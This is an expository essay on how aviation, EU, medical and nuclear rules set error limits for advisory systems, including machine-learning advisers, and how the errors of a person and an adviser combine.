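# Reliability targets for AI systems that advise human decision-makers

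## Advisory systems, their errors and numerical safety limits

An advisory system informs, warns or recommends, and a person makes the decision. For example, a terrain warning system in a cockpit compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm when a collision looks likely. The pilot then decides whether to climb. Similarly, some software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and a radiologist looks at the marks and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. Neither system can act on its own, so its errors cause harm only through what the person does or doesn't do.

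Advisory systems can prevent many deaths. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, credits modern terrain warnings with nearly eliminating controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. This was once among the most common kinds of aviation accident. But advisory systems will sometimes be wrong, and someone has to decide what error rate is acceptable. Aviation authorities have set numerical limits on aircraft equipment failures since the 1960s, and much of the vocabulary for discussing such limits comes from them.

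### Three kinds of error around one hazard

A misleading output is one that is wrong but looks valid, including silence when a warning was due. For example, when an aircraft is descending in cloud towards a ridge, the terrain warning may stay silent, or the display may show low ground where the ridge stands. On a mammogram, the equivalent is a tumour that the system leaves unmarked. The person may still notice the danger unaided, but automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss what the automation did not flag, makes that less likely.

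The alarm may also sound with no ridge ahead. In aviation, a false alert comes from a fault in the alerting system, such as a broken height sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system that works as designed, but in a situation that needs no action, such as when a crew flies past a hill they can see clearly. Either can cause direct harm, such as an abrupt climb into other traffic or, in the clinic, an unnecessary biopsy, and either can lead people to disregard the next alarm. A useful measure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that correspond to a real hazard. If one alert in twenty is real, it is 5%.

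Operator misreading occurs when a system's output is correct but the person misperceives, misunderstands or misapplies it. For example, a pilot may not hear a correct alarm, may mistake it for a different one, or may turn when only climbing would avoid the danger.

Missed alerts and unneeded alerts are naturally counted in different units. A missed alert can occur only on a demand, an occasion when the adviser is needed, such as a real conflict with terrain or a patient with the disease. An unneeded alert can occur at any hour of any flight. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) describes the same split in general safety standards, which use a failure rate for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a failure probability for functions that work only on request, such as a manual safety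 shutdown. An alerting system needs both measures, and to add them up an engineer must also know how often demands arise. If an aircraft meets a real terrain conflict once in 100,000 flight hours, and the warning is silent on one demand in 100, then an unwarned conflict occurs once in 10 million flight hours.

### How engineers set a limit

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance to manufacturers, describes the usual procedure for large aircraft. Engineers first list the failure conditions, which are states that result from failures or errors and affect the aircraft or the people in it. They then grade each condition by the severity of its effects, and the grade sets the maximum probability allowed, which is lower for more severe effects.

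| Severity | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the crew | Required rarity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | None | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Slightly more work | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significant loss of margin | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin | Too distressed or busy to do their tasks reliably | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
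| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1,000 million (10⁻⁹) |

In the fourth column, "probable" means engineers expect the condition at least once in the life of each aircraft, and "extremely improbable" means they do not expect it in the combined life of every aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours logs 60 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences in that time is 0.06.

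A quantitative safety objective sets the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful event per hour, flight or demand. For most failure conditions, the FAA calculates this average by dividing the predicted number of occurrences over the life of the fleet by the fleet's total hours. For a condition that matters only in one phase of flight, it asks for the probability per flight, so that hours spent safely in cruise don't lower the average for a landing aid. The limits are approximate because failure data for components are seldom precise, and the FAA accepts a result within a factor of three of the two strictest limits.

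### Where one in a thousand million came from

The strictest figure comes from the British Civil Aviation Authority's certification of Concorde. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. It reasoned that a new aircraft should therefore have fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

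That limit of 10⁻⁷ covered all catastrophic system failures together, and the FAA describes analysing every one of them to check the total as onerous and somewhat impractical. The British authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since.

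The figure therefore rests on a rough accident rate, a rough fraction and an assumed count. The FAA defends it on the grounds that aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe. However, the FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as proof if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate. The calculation is further limited as a guide for advisory systems because it covered only the tenth of accidents that the authority attributed to systems. A crash after a pilot misreads a correct warning would presumably fall among the other nine tenths, for which the calculation set no number.

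### Fault trees and error budgets

To find out whether a design meets its limit, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the probability of a system failure from the probabilities of component failures. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through its possible causes. The diagram mainly uses two kinds of junction.

An OR gate means that any one cause is enough to produce the failure. Suppose a terrain warning will not sound if its position sensor fails, with probability 1 in 10,000 per flight, or if its computer fails, with probability 2 in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the chance that both parts work is 0.9999 × 0.9998, so the chance that the warning fails is 1 minus that product, or 0.00029998. When probabilities are this small, engineers add them, which gives 3 in 10,000.

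An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together. If an aircraft has two such warnings, the crew goes unwarned only if both fail. If the two fail independently, the probability is 0.0003 × 0.0003, or 9 in 100 million. But if both units use the same terrain map and a ridge is missing from it, both will fail at that ridge, and the product no longer gives the probability that the crew goes unwarned. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for common causes of failure before multiplying the probabilities.

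When a disaster requires two failures (an AND gate), it becomes more likely if one of them can go unnoticed. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a flight lasts 2.5 hours. One part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so its chance of failing during the flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The other fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, but its failure can be detected only by a check every 10 hours, so the chance that it has already failed is 10⁻⁵. The probability of both failures is therefore 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. If the interval between checks is 1,000 hours instead, the second probability rises a hundredfold, and so does the combined probability. This calculation clearly suits warning systems, because a failed alarm is silent, just as a working one is when there is no danger.

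An engineer can also work down the tree from the limit to produce an error budget, which divides a quantitative safety objective among the possible causes of harm. For example, if the limit were 10 harmful events per 100 million flight hours for an adviser and its user together, the designer might allow 5 for misleading outputs, 1 for unneeded alerts and 4 for operator misreading. Any split that adds up to 10 meets the limit, so the choice depends on which cause is cheapest to reduce and which the designer can measure.

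### Why software has a level and no failure rate

The fault tree works well for hardware because parts wear out and break at rates that people can observe. Software doesn't wear out or break, and Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification for its whole life. A program with a mistake in it fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the mistake, and because those inputs arrive by chance, its errors in service occur at random. If each input has a probability p of triggering an error, the chance of at least one error in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

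A failure rate for software makes sense as an idea, but it is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli took a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission and calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see a single failure. The wait is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is far too few for a sound estimate. Fixing mistakes as they appear and extrapolating the improvement did not solve the problem either. For six experimental programs, finding just the last mistake that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

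The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which the 2024 guidance replaced, had taken a similar view, that it was not feasible to assess how many software errors remained after development, or of what kinds. Aviation therefore controls how software is developed. A development assurance level sets how rigorously software or hardware must be developed, based on how severe its failure would be. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the present scale for software to a 1992 revision of the industry's guidance. The scale runs from level A, for software whose misbehaviour could have the worst effects on an aircraft, to level E, which carries no requirements.

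The levels differ in, among other things, how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. For example, a line of code might sound an alarm if the ground is close and the aircraft is descending. Under the rules Holloway sets out, level C requires the tests to run every statement at least once, which one test with both conditions true will do. Level B requires every decision to come out both true and false, so the developer adds a test with both conditions false. Those two tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A tests would catch that mistake because they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

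None of this yields a probability. People have checked Level A software very thoroughly, but the fault tree has no entry for its remaining mistakes. Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that engineers have divided safety objectives only among hardware items in conventional aircraft systems. An error budget for a conventional adviser therefore leaves out software mistakes, one of the likelier sources of misleading output.

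Testing is more feasible when the limit is less strict, however. At 10⁻³ per hour, the limit for a minor condition, the same reasoning means that one machine would be expected to have its first failure after about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. This matters for learned components, whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than written as explicit rules, such as the image recogniser in mammogram software. Kläs and colleagues argue that a target probability suits these components because mistakes are likely to remain and methods exist for estimating how often use will trigger them. Any such estimate holds only within the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For a mammogram reader, that might mean certain makes of scanner and certain groups of patients. Established safety methods suit learned components poorly in other respects, because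 engineers have no written rules to inspect.

### The consequence depends on the person

Grading the severity of a failure requires knowing its effect. Physics largely determines the effect when a wing or fuel pump fails, but when an advisory system fails, the effect depends on what the person does next. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider, when grading a failure, whether the crew can notice and correct it, and what happens if they act late or not at all. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. Its safety assessment rates loss of the warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots' own lookout remains the main barrier. If pilots came to rely on the camera to spot the signs, losing the warning would deserve a more severe grade.

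Some safety analysts also include the pilot in the fault tree by using a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. The FAA does not consider such figures feasible for flight crews. An analysis may instead treat the crew's response as successful if specialists judge that the crew will recognise the indication and that responding will not overload them, which amounts to a human error probability of zero. The FAA's list of failures for an advisory system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, includes false alerts, misleading information and loss of the function, but not a correct alert that the pilot misreads.

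The reliability a warning needs depends on how often the pilot catches its failures. In a hypothetical example, a terrain warning fails to sound on one in 1,000 demands (the occasions when it should sound). A pilot who independently monitors height and position catches 99% of these failures, so a collision follows on one in 100,000 demands. A pilot who has come to rely on the alarm catches only half of them, so a collision follows on one in 2,000. To bring the second pilot's collision rate down to the first's, the warning could fail on only one in 50,000 demands.

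## What published rules require of advisory equipment

Because manufacturers must be able to meet a published rule and inspectors must be able to check it, the rules for advisory equipment show which errors the authorities thought they could quantify. For conventional aviation equipment, they have set numerical requirements for faults in the adviser and, in collision avoidance, for the quality of its advice. They have mostly addressed nuisance alerts and operator misreading through design rules that set no rate. The newer rules for advisers built with machine learning focus on how a developer builds, tests and documents the system.

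### Cockpit alerts

US rules for large aircraft require manufacturers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, but set no maximum rate for either. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) explains how to comply. A manufacturer should prevent unnecessary alerts from appearing, remove an alert once the condition has passed, and give the crew a way to silence an alarm that a fault has set off. The silencing control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot uses it out of habit. A system may also block an alert when it would only distract the crew.

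The FAA warns that frequent unneeded alerts add to the crew's work and reduce their trust in the system, and the crew may then ignore a real alert. The agency therefore had reason to want a limit on nuisance alerts, but such a limit is presumably hard to write into an equipment standard. An engineer can measure on a test bench how often a sensor breaks, but how often a working alarm sounds unnecessarily depends on where the aircraft flies. The same terrain warning might sound every week on an aircraft that serves mountain valleys and almost never on one that crosses plains.

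The FAA treats operator misreading as a problem for the designer. For example, a crew should have no foreseeable way to misread a fire warning for one engine as a warning for another. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow. Advisory messages can't be green, because crews read green as normal. Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, for example with a light and a spoken message. The manufacturer tests the alerts with pilots of varied backgrounds and looks for errors and confusion, but the FAA does not specify how many of the pilots must respond correctly. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), describes an industry method for anticipating what a qualified crew might wrongly do or fail to do in normal and abnormal conditions.

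An alert does get a numerical reliability target when it guards against a dangerous failure elsewhere in the aircraft. Under the FAA's general guidance on system safety, if a failure would be catastrophic when the crew doesn't know of it, the combination of that failure and a missed alert must be extremely improbable, or about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the part fails once in 100,000 hours and the alert fails independently, the alert may fail to sound for no more than one in 10,000 of those failures. Engineers can work out this per-demand limit because they know how often the part will fail. However, the calculation assumes that the crew responds correctly whenever the alert sounds.

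### Terrain warnings

For terrain warnings, the limit covers faults in the computer. The FAA's minimum standard for this equipment, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), classifies a false terrain warning, misleading information and a loss of function that the crew doesn't know about as major conditions when a computer malfunction causes them. On the FAA's scale, "major" means a limit of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A change-marked text of the equivalent European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) standard, *ETSO-C151b*, also classifies a misleading terrain display or an unannounced loss as major, and it includes the limit itself, less than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

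These grades apply to Class A and Class B units. According to the FAA's *TSO-C151c* (2012), Class C units are for voluntary use on aircraft that don't have to carry a terrain warning system. The limit for Class C units is 100 times looser because the same malfunctions count only as minor.

In every class, a loss of terrain warnings is minor if the crew knows about it, because they can watch the terrain by other means. Without a failure message, they may take silence as a sign of safety. False warnings and unannounced losses have the same limit. An unannounced loss could lead to a crash, but only if the aircraft is also heading for the ground, which is rare. A false warning causes a needless climb, which is less serious, but it affects the crew every time.

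The share of demands that a warning misses depends on how often faults occur and how long they stay hidden, but an hourly limit covers only how often they occur. Suppose a unit fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If it tests itself at the start of every two-hour flight, it is out of action for about one hour in 100,000 and misses about that share of demands. If mechanics find such faults only at a check every 1,000 hours, the unit is out of action for about one hour in 200. Both units meet the hourly limit, but the second misses about 500 times as many demands.

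The FAA has a rule of thumb for hidden failures that could combine with others to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. It accepts a design if the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure may go unnoticed is no more than one in 1,000. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore allows up to 100 hours between checks.

The hourly limit also leaves out some of the errors that matter most to the crew. The computer has presumably not malfunctioned if a ridge is missing from the stored map, if the alarm's built-in rule triggers it too late for a particular approach, or if the crew gets a nuisance alert. The FAA addresses this kind of performance through functional tests, which a unit passes or fails under set conditions. It also requires development assurance for the software, at level C for a major condition. A manufacturer can meet both requirements without estimating how often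 the warning will be wrong in service.

### Cockpit displays

Displays give the crew information, not instructions, and the limits for them are much stricter in some cases. *AC 25-11B* (2014), the FAA's guidance on electronic displays, gives examples of failures and their usual grades. The figures in the last column below come from the FAA's general scale.

| Failure | Usual grade | Approximate limit per flight hour |
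|---|---|---|
| Misleading attitude (pitch and bank) on both primary displays | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Misleading attitude on one primary display | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Misleading readings for more than one engine | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Missing readings for more than one engine | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Misleading weather radar picture | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Misleading crew alerts | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Loss of all crew alerting displays | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
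| Misleading crew procedures | Major to catastrophic | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ |

The severity grades already take into account whether the crew is likely to notice an error. The FAA counts an error as misleading only if it is hard or impossible to detect, so that the crew assumes the display is correct. Errors that the system flags or the crew can easily detect are not counted as misleading. A wrong attitude reading on one display is graded as less severe than on both, presumably because two pilots with different readings will notice that something is wrong. False engine readings are graded one level worse than missing ones, so the limit on their probability is 100 times stricter.

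In setting the engine grades, the FAA also assumes that an electronic control keeps each engine within safe limits whatever the display shows. If the crew's reading of the instruments were the main protection instead, missing readings for more than one engine would be graded catastrophic, and their limit would tighten from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹.

Misleading procedures are the closest match in the table to an AI system that recommends an action. An electronic checklist that shows the wrong steps for an engine fire gives bad advice, and pilots are trained to follow checklists. The FAA gives a range spanning a factor of 10,000 for this failure and leaves the manufacturer to decide the grade for each procedure and situation. A general-purpose adviser would be harder to grade because its designer could not list all the procedures it might recommend.

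The FAA presents the whole list as examples, so a manufacturer must assess its own design and agree on the severity grades with the agency. If the severity is in doubt, a test in a laboratory, simulator or aircraft may be needed to confirm it. Such a test can show how pilots respond to a misleading display, but the result is used to choose the grade, not to calculate a rate of human error.

### Collision avoidance and the risk ratio

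Collision avoidance is the main case in which an authority has set a numerical standard for the quality of advice. TCAS, the system on airliners, tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, and the pilots look for the aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that they don't send both aircraft the same way.

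Engineers measure the benefit with a risk ratio, which is the number of collisions expected with the system divided by the number expected without it. A ratio of 1 means the system doesn't change the number of collisions, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents them all. The ratio counts both collisions the system fails to prevent, such as when it gives no warning, and collisions its instructions cause. Suppose 100 pairs of aircraft would collide without the system. If it saves 88 of those pairs but steers 6 other pairs into each other, there are 18 collisions and the ratio is 0.18.

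The limits are in ICAO's *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2014). ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is the United Nations agency whose standards countries write into their own rules. Fiji's civil aviation authority, for example, adopted the same volume directly in CAAF's *SD-ATELCOM Volume IV* (2025). The highest risk ratio that ICAO allows depends on the other aircraft:

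- 0.18 if the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system
- 0.32 if it has one but its crew does not respond
- 0.04 if it has one and its crew responds.

When the other crew ignores its advisory, the permitted risk is therefore eight times as high as when it complies.

ICAO also limits nuisance advisories to 6% of resolution advisories when the aircraft is flying nearly level, and 8% when it is climbing or descending faster than 400 feet per minute. The limits can be this low, even though collisions are rare, because an advisory counts as a nuisance only if the two aircraft would have stayed outside set distances of each other without it. If they would have passed inside those distances without colliding, the advisory still counts as justified, so the positive predictive value for actual collisions is much lower than 92% or 94%.

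ICAO could set such limits because assessors use simulations to test the logic, the rules by which the computer chooses an advisory. The simulations use standard measurement errors and a standard model of how aircraft meet and how pilots respond. Every manufacturer's logic therefore faces the same demands and the same opportunities for nuisance alerts, which a rule for cockpit alerts in general could not ensure. Because the tests cover only the logic, the risk ratio does not describe the whole system in service. It leaves out, for instance, collisions that TCAS prevents by prompting the pilots to look out of the window.

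### The five-second pilot

The standard pilot follows every advisory quickly. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) requires pilots to meet the same figures. They must begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity). If TCAS then strengthens or reverses the advisory, they must respond within 2.5 seconds, at 0.35 g.

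A few seconds' delay in the pilot's response makes a large difference to the height gained. TCAS gives a nominal warning of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on the sensitivity setting. Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets a climb advisory 25 seconds before its closest approach to another aircraft. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds at 0.25 g, the aircraft reaches the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute about 3 seconds later and has gained about 460 feet by the closest point. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, it has gained about 335 feet.

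The risk ratio rises quickly if some pilots don't respond. Suppose the logic just meets the limit of 0.18 against an aircraft with no collision avoidance system, and one pilot in five ignores the advisory, leaving the original risk unchanged. The overall ratio is then 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.344, nearly double the ratio for the logic alone. The standard doesn't include this calculation. Flight records are needed to check whether pilots in service match the standard pilot.

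The FAA uses training and instructions to bring real pilots closer to the model. It tells them to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller instructs them otherwise, except when something such as a stall warning or a terrain alarm takes priority. It also objects to calling an unwanted advisory a "nuisance alert", arguing that the system is working as designed and that the crew may not be able to judge the threat in time. This is in tension with ICAO's limit, which counts nuisance alerts. A designer can classify alerts after a simulated encounter, but a pilot who tries to do so in flight may use up the five seconds.

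In one case, the authorities revised advisory equipment partly because pilots misread it. The logic in TCAS version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when the situation required it, and crews often responded to its "Adjust vertical speed" advisory by manoeuvring in the wrong direction. Analysts combined both problems into one estimate of mid-air collision risk, 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one collision every three years in European airspace. This was above the tolerable rate. Version 7.1 reduced both problems by improving the reversal logic and replacing the confusing advisory with "Level off, level off".

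### Where the collision avoidance figures come from

ICAO based its limits for the logic on what existing systems compliant with TCAS version 7.1 achieved, according to a note in its *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020). The FAA, by contrast, derived its 10⁻⁹ figure by working down from an accident rate. Manufacturers can certainly meet a limit based on existing equipment, but such a limit does not by itself establish that the remaining risk is tolerable.

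The same proposals include a correction that shows why published figures should be copied with care. TCAS keeps a track, a record of successive positions, for each aircraft it detects, and a false track is one that doesn't correspond to a real aircraft. For Mode S, the newer type of transponder, the standard had required fewer than one in a million established tracks to be false. ICAO proposed raising this limit to 0.1%, or one in 1,000, and raising the limit for older types from 1% to 1.2%. It said a review had found the old figures to be incorrect. The Mode S limit, one of the strictest-looking numbers in the standard, had therefore been wrong by a factor of 1,000 while the equipment was already in wide use.

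ICAO adopted the amendment in March 2022, mainly to admit a newer system, ACAS X (*Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV*, 2022). In simulations, the version for large airliners reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS version 7.1, and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. The logic of ACAS X is a large table of numbers that a computer optimised against a probabilistic model of the airspace. Nobody wrote the entries as explicit rules, though the table is not a learned component in the usual sense. ICAO could admit the system because the performance limits apply to what the logic does in an encounter, not to how it computes its output.

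### Detect-and-avoid on uncrewed aircraft

A drone has no pilot on board to look out for other traffic, so its operator needs another way to detect and avoid it. *Annex D* (2024), part of a risk assessment method from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, sets maximum risk ratios for this task. The limit depends on how likely the drone is to meet crewed aircraft. The quietest category of airspace has no limit. The limit is 0.66 in the next category, 0.33 in the one after that and 0.1 in the busiest.

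A ratio of 0.66 is a modest requirement, since it allows two thirds of the collisions that would occur with no detection. To show compliance, the operator's plan should detect about half of the aircraft in the relevant volume of air in the 0.66 category, and about 90% in the 0.33 category. An adviser that misses half of what it should detect would be unacceptable in most other settings, but it can be enough here because the airspace is quiet, so the operator needs only a small further reduction in risk.

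The drone method also differs from ICAO's in what it counts. *Annex D* divides the task into detecting the other aircraft, deciding what to do, sending the command, carrying it out and checking the result. For many drones, a remote pilot makes the decision. The ratio for the whole task therefore includes, at least in principle, pilot errors such as misreading the screen or deciding too late, although the method gives no separate allowance for them.

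### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI applications by how they divide work between the system and the person. Level 1, where most advisory systems belong, covers assistance to a human. Level 2 covers teams in which a human and an AI system cooperate or collaborate. Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the user may be at a remote location or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026).

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, which gives guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications, describes what the agency expects to ask of applicants. Its central idea is learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to components that learn from data. Developers have to show that the training and test data are correct, complete and representative, and that the component is robust and free of unintended behaviour. EASA also wants them to define the conditions of use, assess safety,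 explain outputs to users and plan for errors. The requirements grow with the risk of the application.

Issue 02 covers human factors much more fully than the older equipment standards do. About 35 of its 283 pages deal with explanations for users, task sharing, interface style, and the management of errors and failures. But these pages again set objectives for design and evaluation. EASA lists two of the main challenges as people's limited ability to understand the system and the sharing of authority between the person and the AI. It proposes to address both through system design, as the FAA did with colours and wording.

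The paper's examples range from advice to control. One system suggests a radio frequency to the pilot, another uses a camera to guide landings, and a third taxis the aircraft automatically. EASA applied its guidelines to these cases only in part, and describes the whole paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Applicants can use it to see what the agency is likely to expect, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

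In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and extends the guidance to more techniques. These include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap, and a consolidation phase is to follow.

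SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry bodies that write technical standards for aviation, have a joint committee working on a standard to accompany these rules. Numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, it covers the development process for machine learning. When EASA published Issue 02, it listed the committee's work as unfinished and planned to draw on the result for its ways of showing compliance. Like DO-178C for conventional software, the standard describes a process, so it does not give manufacturers an error rate to use for a learned component.

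### The EU's AI Act and its aviation counterpart

The European Union's AI Act, a general law adopted in 2024, covers accuracy and human oversight in separate articles. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". If a system finds 90% of tumours, for example, the provider must disclose that figure, but another authority or the buyer would have to decide whether it is enough.

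Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements address both users who misread the output and users who follow wrong advice, but the article sets no limit on how often a user may fail. For systems that use biometric data to identify people at a distance, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles an AND gate in a fault tree, since both people must err for a wrong match to be confirmed, but they are unlikely to err independently when they see the same convincing output.

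As adopted, the Act applied these duties to a list of sensitive uses from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The Act applies to aircraft equipment only indirectly, because Article 108 requires EU institutions to take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules. EASA responded in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The proposal starts with the aviation domains that the Act identifies, and EASA wants its framework to be extendable to others later. The agency expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. This suggests that the existing limits for failure conditions would still apply to an aircraft whose advisory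 system uses machine learning, and that the new specifications would govern how a manufacturer justifies its trust in the machine-learned part.

### Medicine and nuclear power

A 2016 US law exempts some clinical decision support software from being classed as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. These conditions set no maximum error rate. The exemption relies instead on the professional to catch errors, on the assumption that a doctor who can check the reasons will not simply accept a wrong answer.

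Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram does analyse an image, so it remains a device. Unlike the aviation standards, US rules require the makers of such products to present evidence that readers perform better with the software than without it. Suitable measures include sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom readers identify, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom they correctly clear. A reader who overlooks a correct mark or accepts a wrong one will lower these scores, so the test captures all three sources of error. The rules do not set a fixed sensitivity or specificity that readers must reach.

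Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets goals and leaves the method to the company that runs the site. The company must show in a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence, that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator takes the same approach to AI. A company that wanted to use a machine-learning adviser in a control room would therefore have to propose its own reliability figure and defend both the figure and its assumptions about the staff who use the advice.

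### How the rules divide the three errors

The table compares what the rules ask for under each source of error.

| Rules | Misleading output | Unneeded alerts | Operator misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit alerts (FAA) | Limit follows from the function that the alert protects | Minimise; no rate | Prevent through design; no rate |
| Terrain warnings (FAA) | About 10⁻⁵ per hour for computer faults | Same limit for false alerts; none for nuisance alerts | No rate |
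| Cockpit displays (FAA) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour | No rate | No rate |
| TCAS logic (ICAO) | Risk ratio of 0.04 to 0.32 | 6% or 8% of advisories | Pilot assumed to respond correctly |
| Drone detect-and-avoid (*Annex D*) | Risk ratio of 0.1 to 0.66 | No rate | Included in the risk ratio |
| Learned advisers (EASA) | Learning assurance | Design objectives | Design objectives |
| EU AI Act | Provider declares accuracy | Part of declared accuracy, if measured | Design for oversight; no rate |
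| US image-marking software | Included in reader performance | Included in reader performance | Included in reader performance |

The rules on learned components follow aviation's practice with conventional software in relying on process. However, the most direct evidence about a learned component is its error rate on test data, so regulators will see error rates in every application, even if they have not published a number to compare them with.

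Only the drone ratios and the US reader studies come close to setting a requirement for the person and the adviser together. The drone ratio is a limit, but in the lower categories a designer may show compliance by meeting criteria for detection and response, without measuring the ratio. Reader studies do measure people's performance with the equipment, but the readers need only do better than they did unaided. Neither rule limits each of the three sources of error separately, so a manufacturer could satisfy either one with an accurate detector and a confusing screen, or with a weaker detector whose output people seldom misread.

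## Probability models of a person using an adviser

To set one limit for a person and an adviser together, an engineer needs to calculate how often their joint decision will be wrong. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) compared two models for this in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. Their example was mammogram software, and they considered only patients with cancer, so the machine fails by not marking the tumour and the reader fails by not calling the patient back.

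A clinical trial can measure how well a reader and the software perform together. But fewer than 1% of the people screened have breast cancer, so trial organisers include a much higher proportion of cancers to keep the trial short, and readers may behave differently as a result. With a model built from separate error rates, an analyst can replace the trial's mix of patients with the clinic's, or estimate the effect of a better detector before anyone builds it.

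### The parallel model

The parallel model follows the intended use of the software. The reader first searches the films alone, then looks at the software's marks and examines anything new. The tumour goes unexamined only if both the reader and the software miss it, which is an AND gate. The reader then decides, without help, whether each suspicious feature is likely to be cancer. The patient is therefore wrongly sent home if both searches miss the tumour, or if at least one finds it and the reader dismisses it.

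If all these failures are independent, three rates determine the total failure rate. Suppose the machine misses 10% of tumours, the reader misses 20%, and the reader dismisses 5% of the tumours that come up for examination. Then 2% of tumours (0.1 × 0.2) are missed by both. The reader dismisses 5% of the other 98%, which is 4.9% of all tumours, so the total failure rate is 6.9%.

Strigini and colleagues rejected this model even though it matches the instructions. Readers may search differently when they know the software will check the films too, so an analyst can't safely take their miss rate from the plentiful data on readers working alone. Readers may not find and judge features in separate steps, in which case nobody can measure the two error rates. They may also judge a feature differently if the software pointed it out. A clinic could try to design its procedure so that the model holds,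 but it would need evidence that readers follow the procedure.

Independence is also doubtful because some tumours are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of all tumours are easy, and the machine misses 2% of them and the reader 5%. On the difficult half, the machine misses 18% and the reader 35%. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But the share of tumours that both miss is 0.1% in the easy half and 6.3% in the difficult half, which averages 3.2% instead of the 2% expected under independence. This happens even if the reader and the machine never influence each other.

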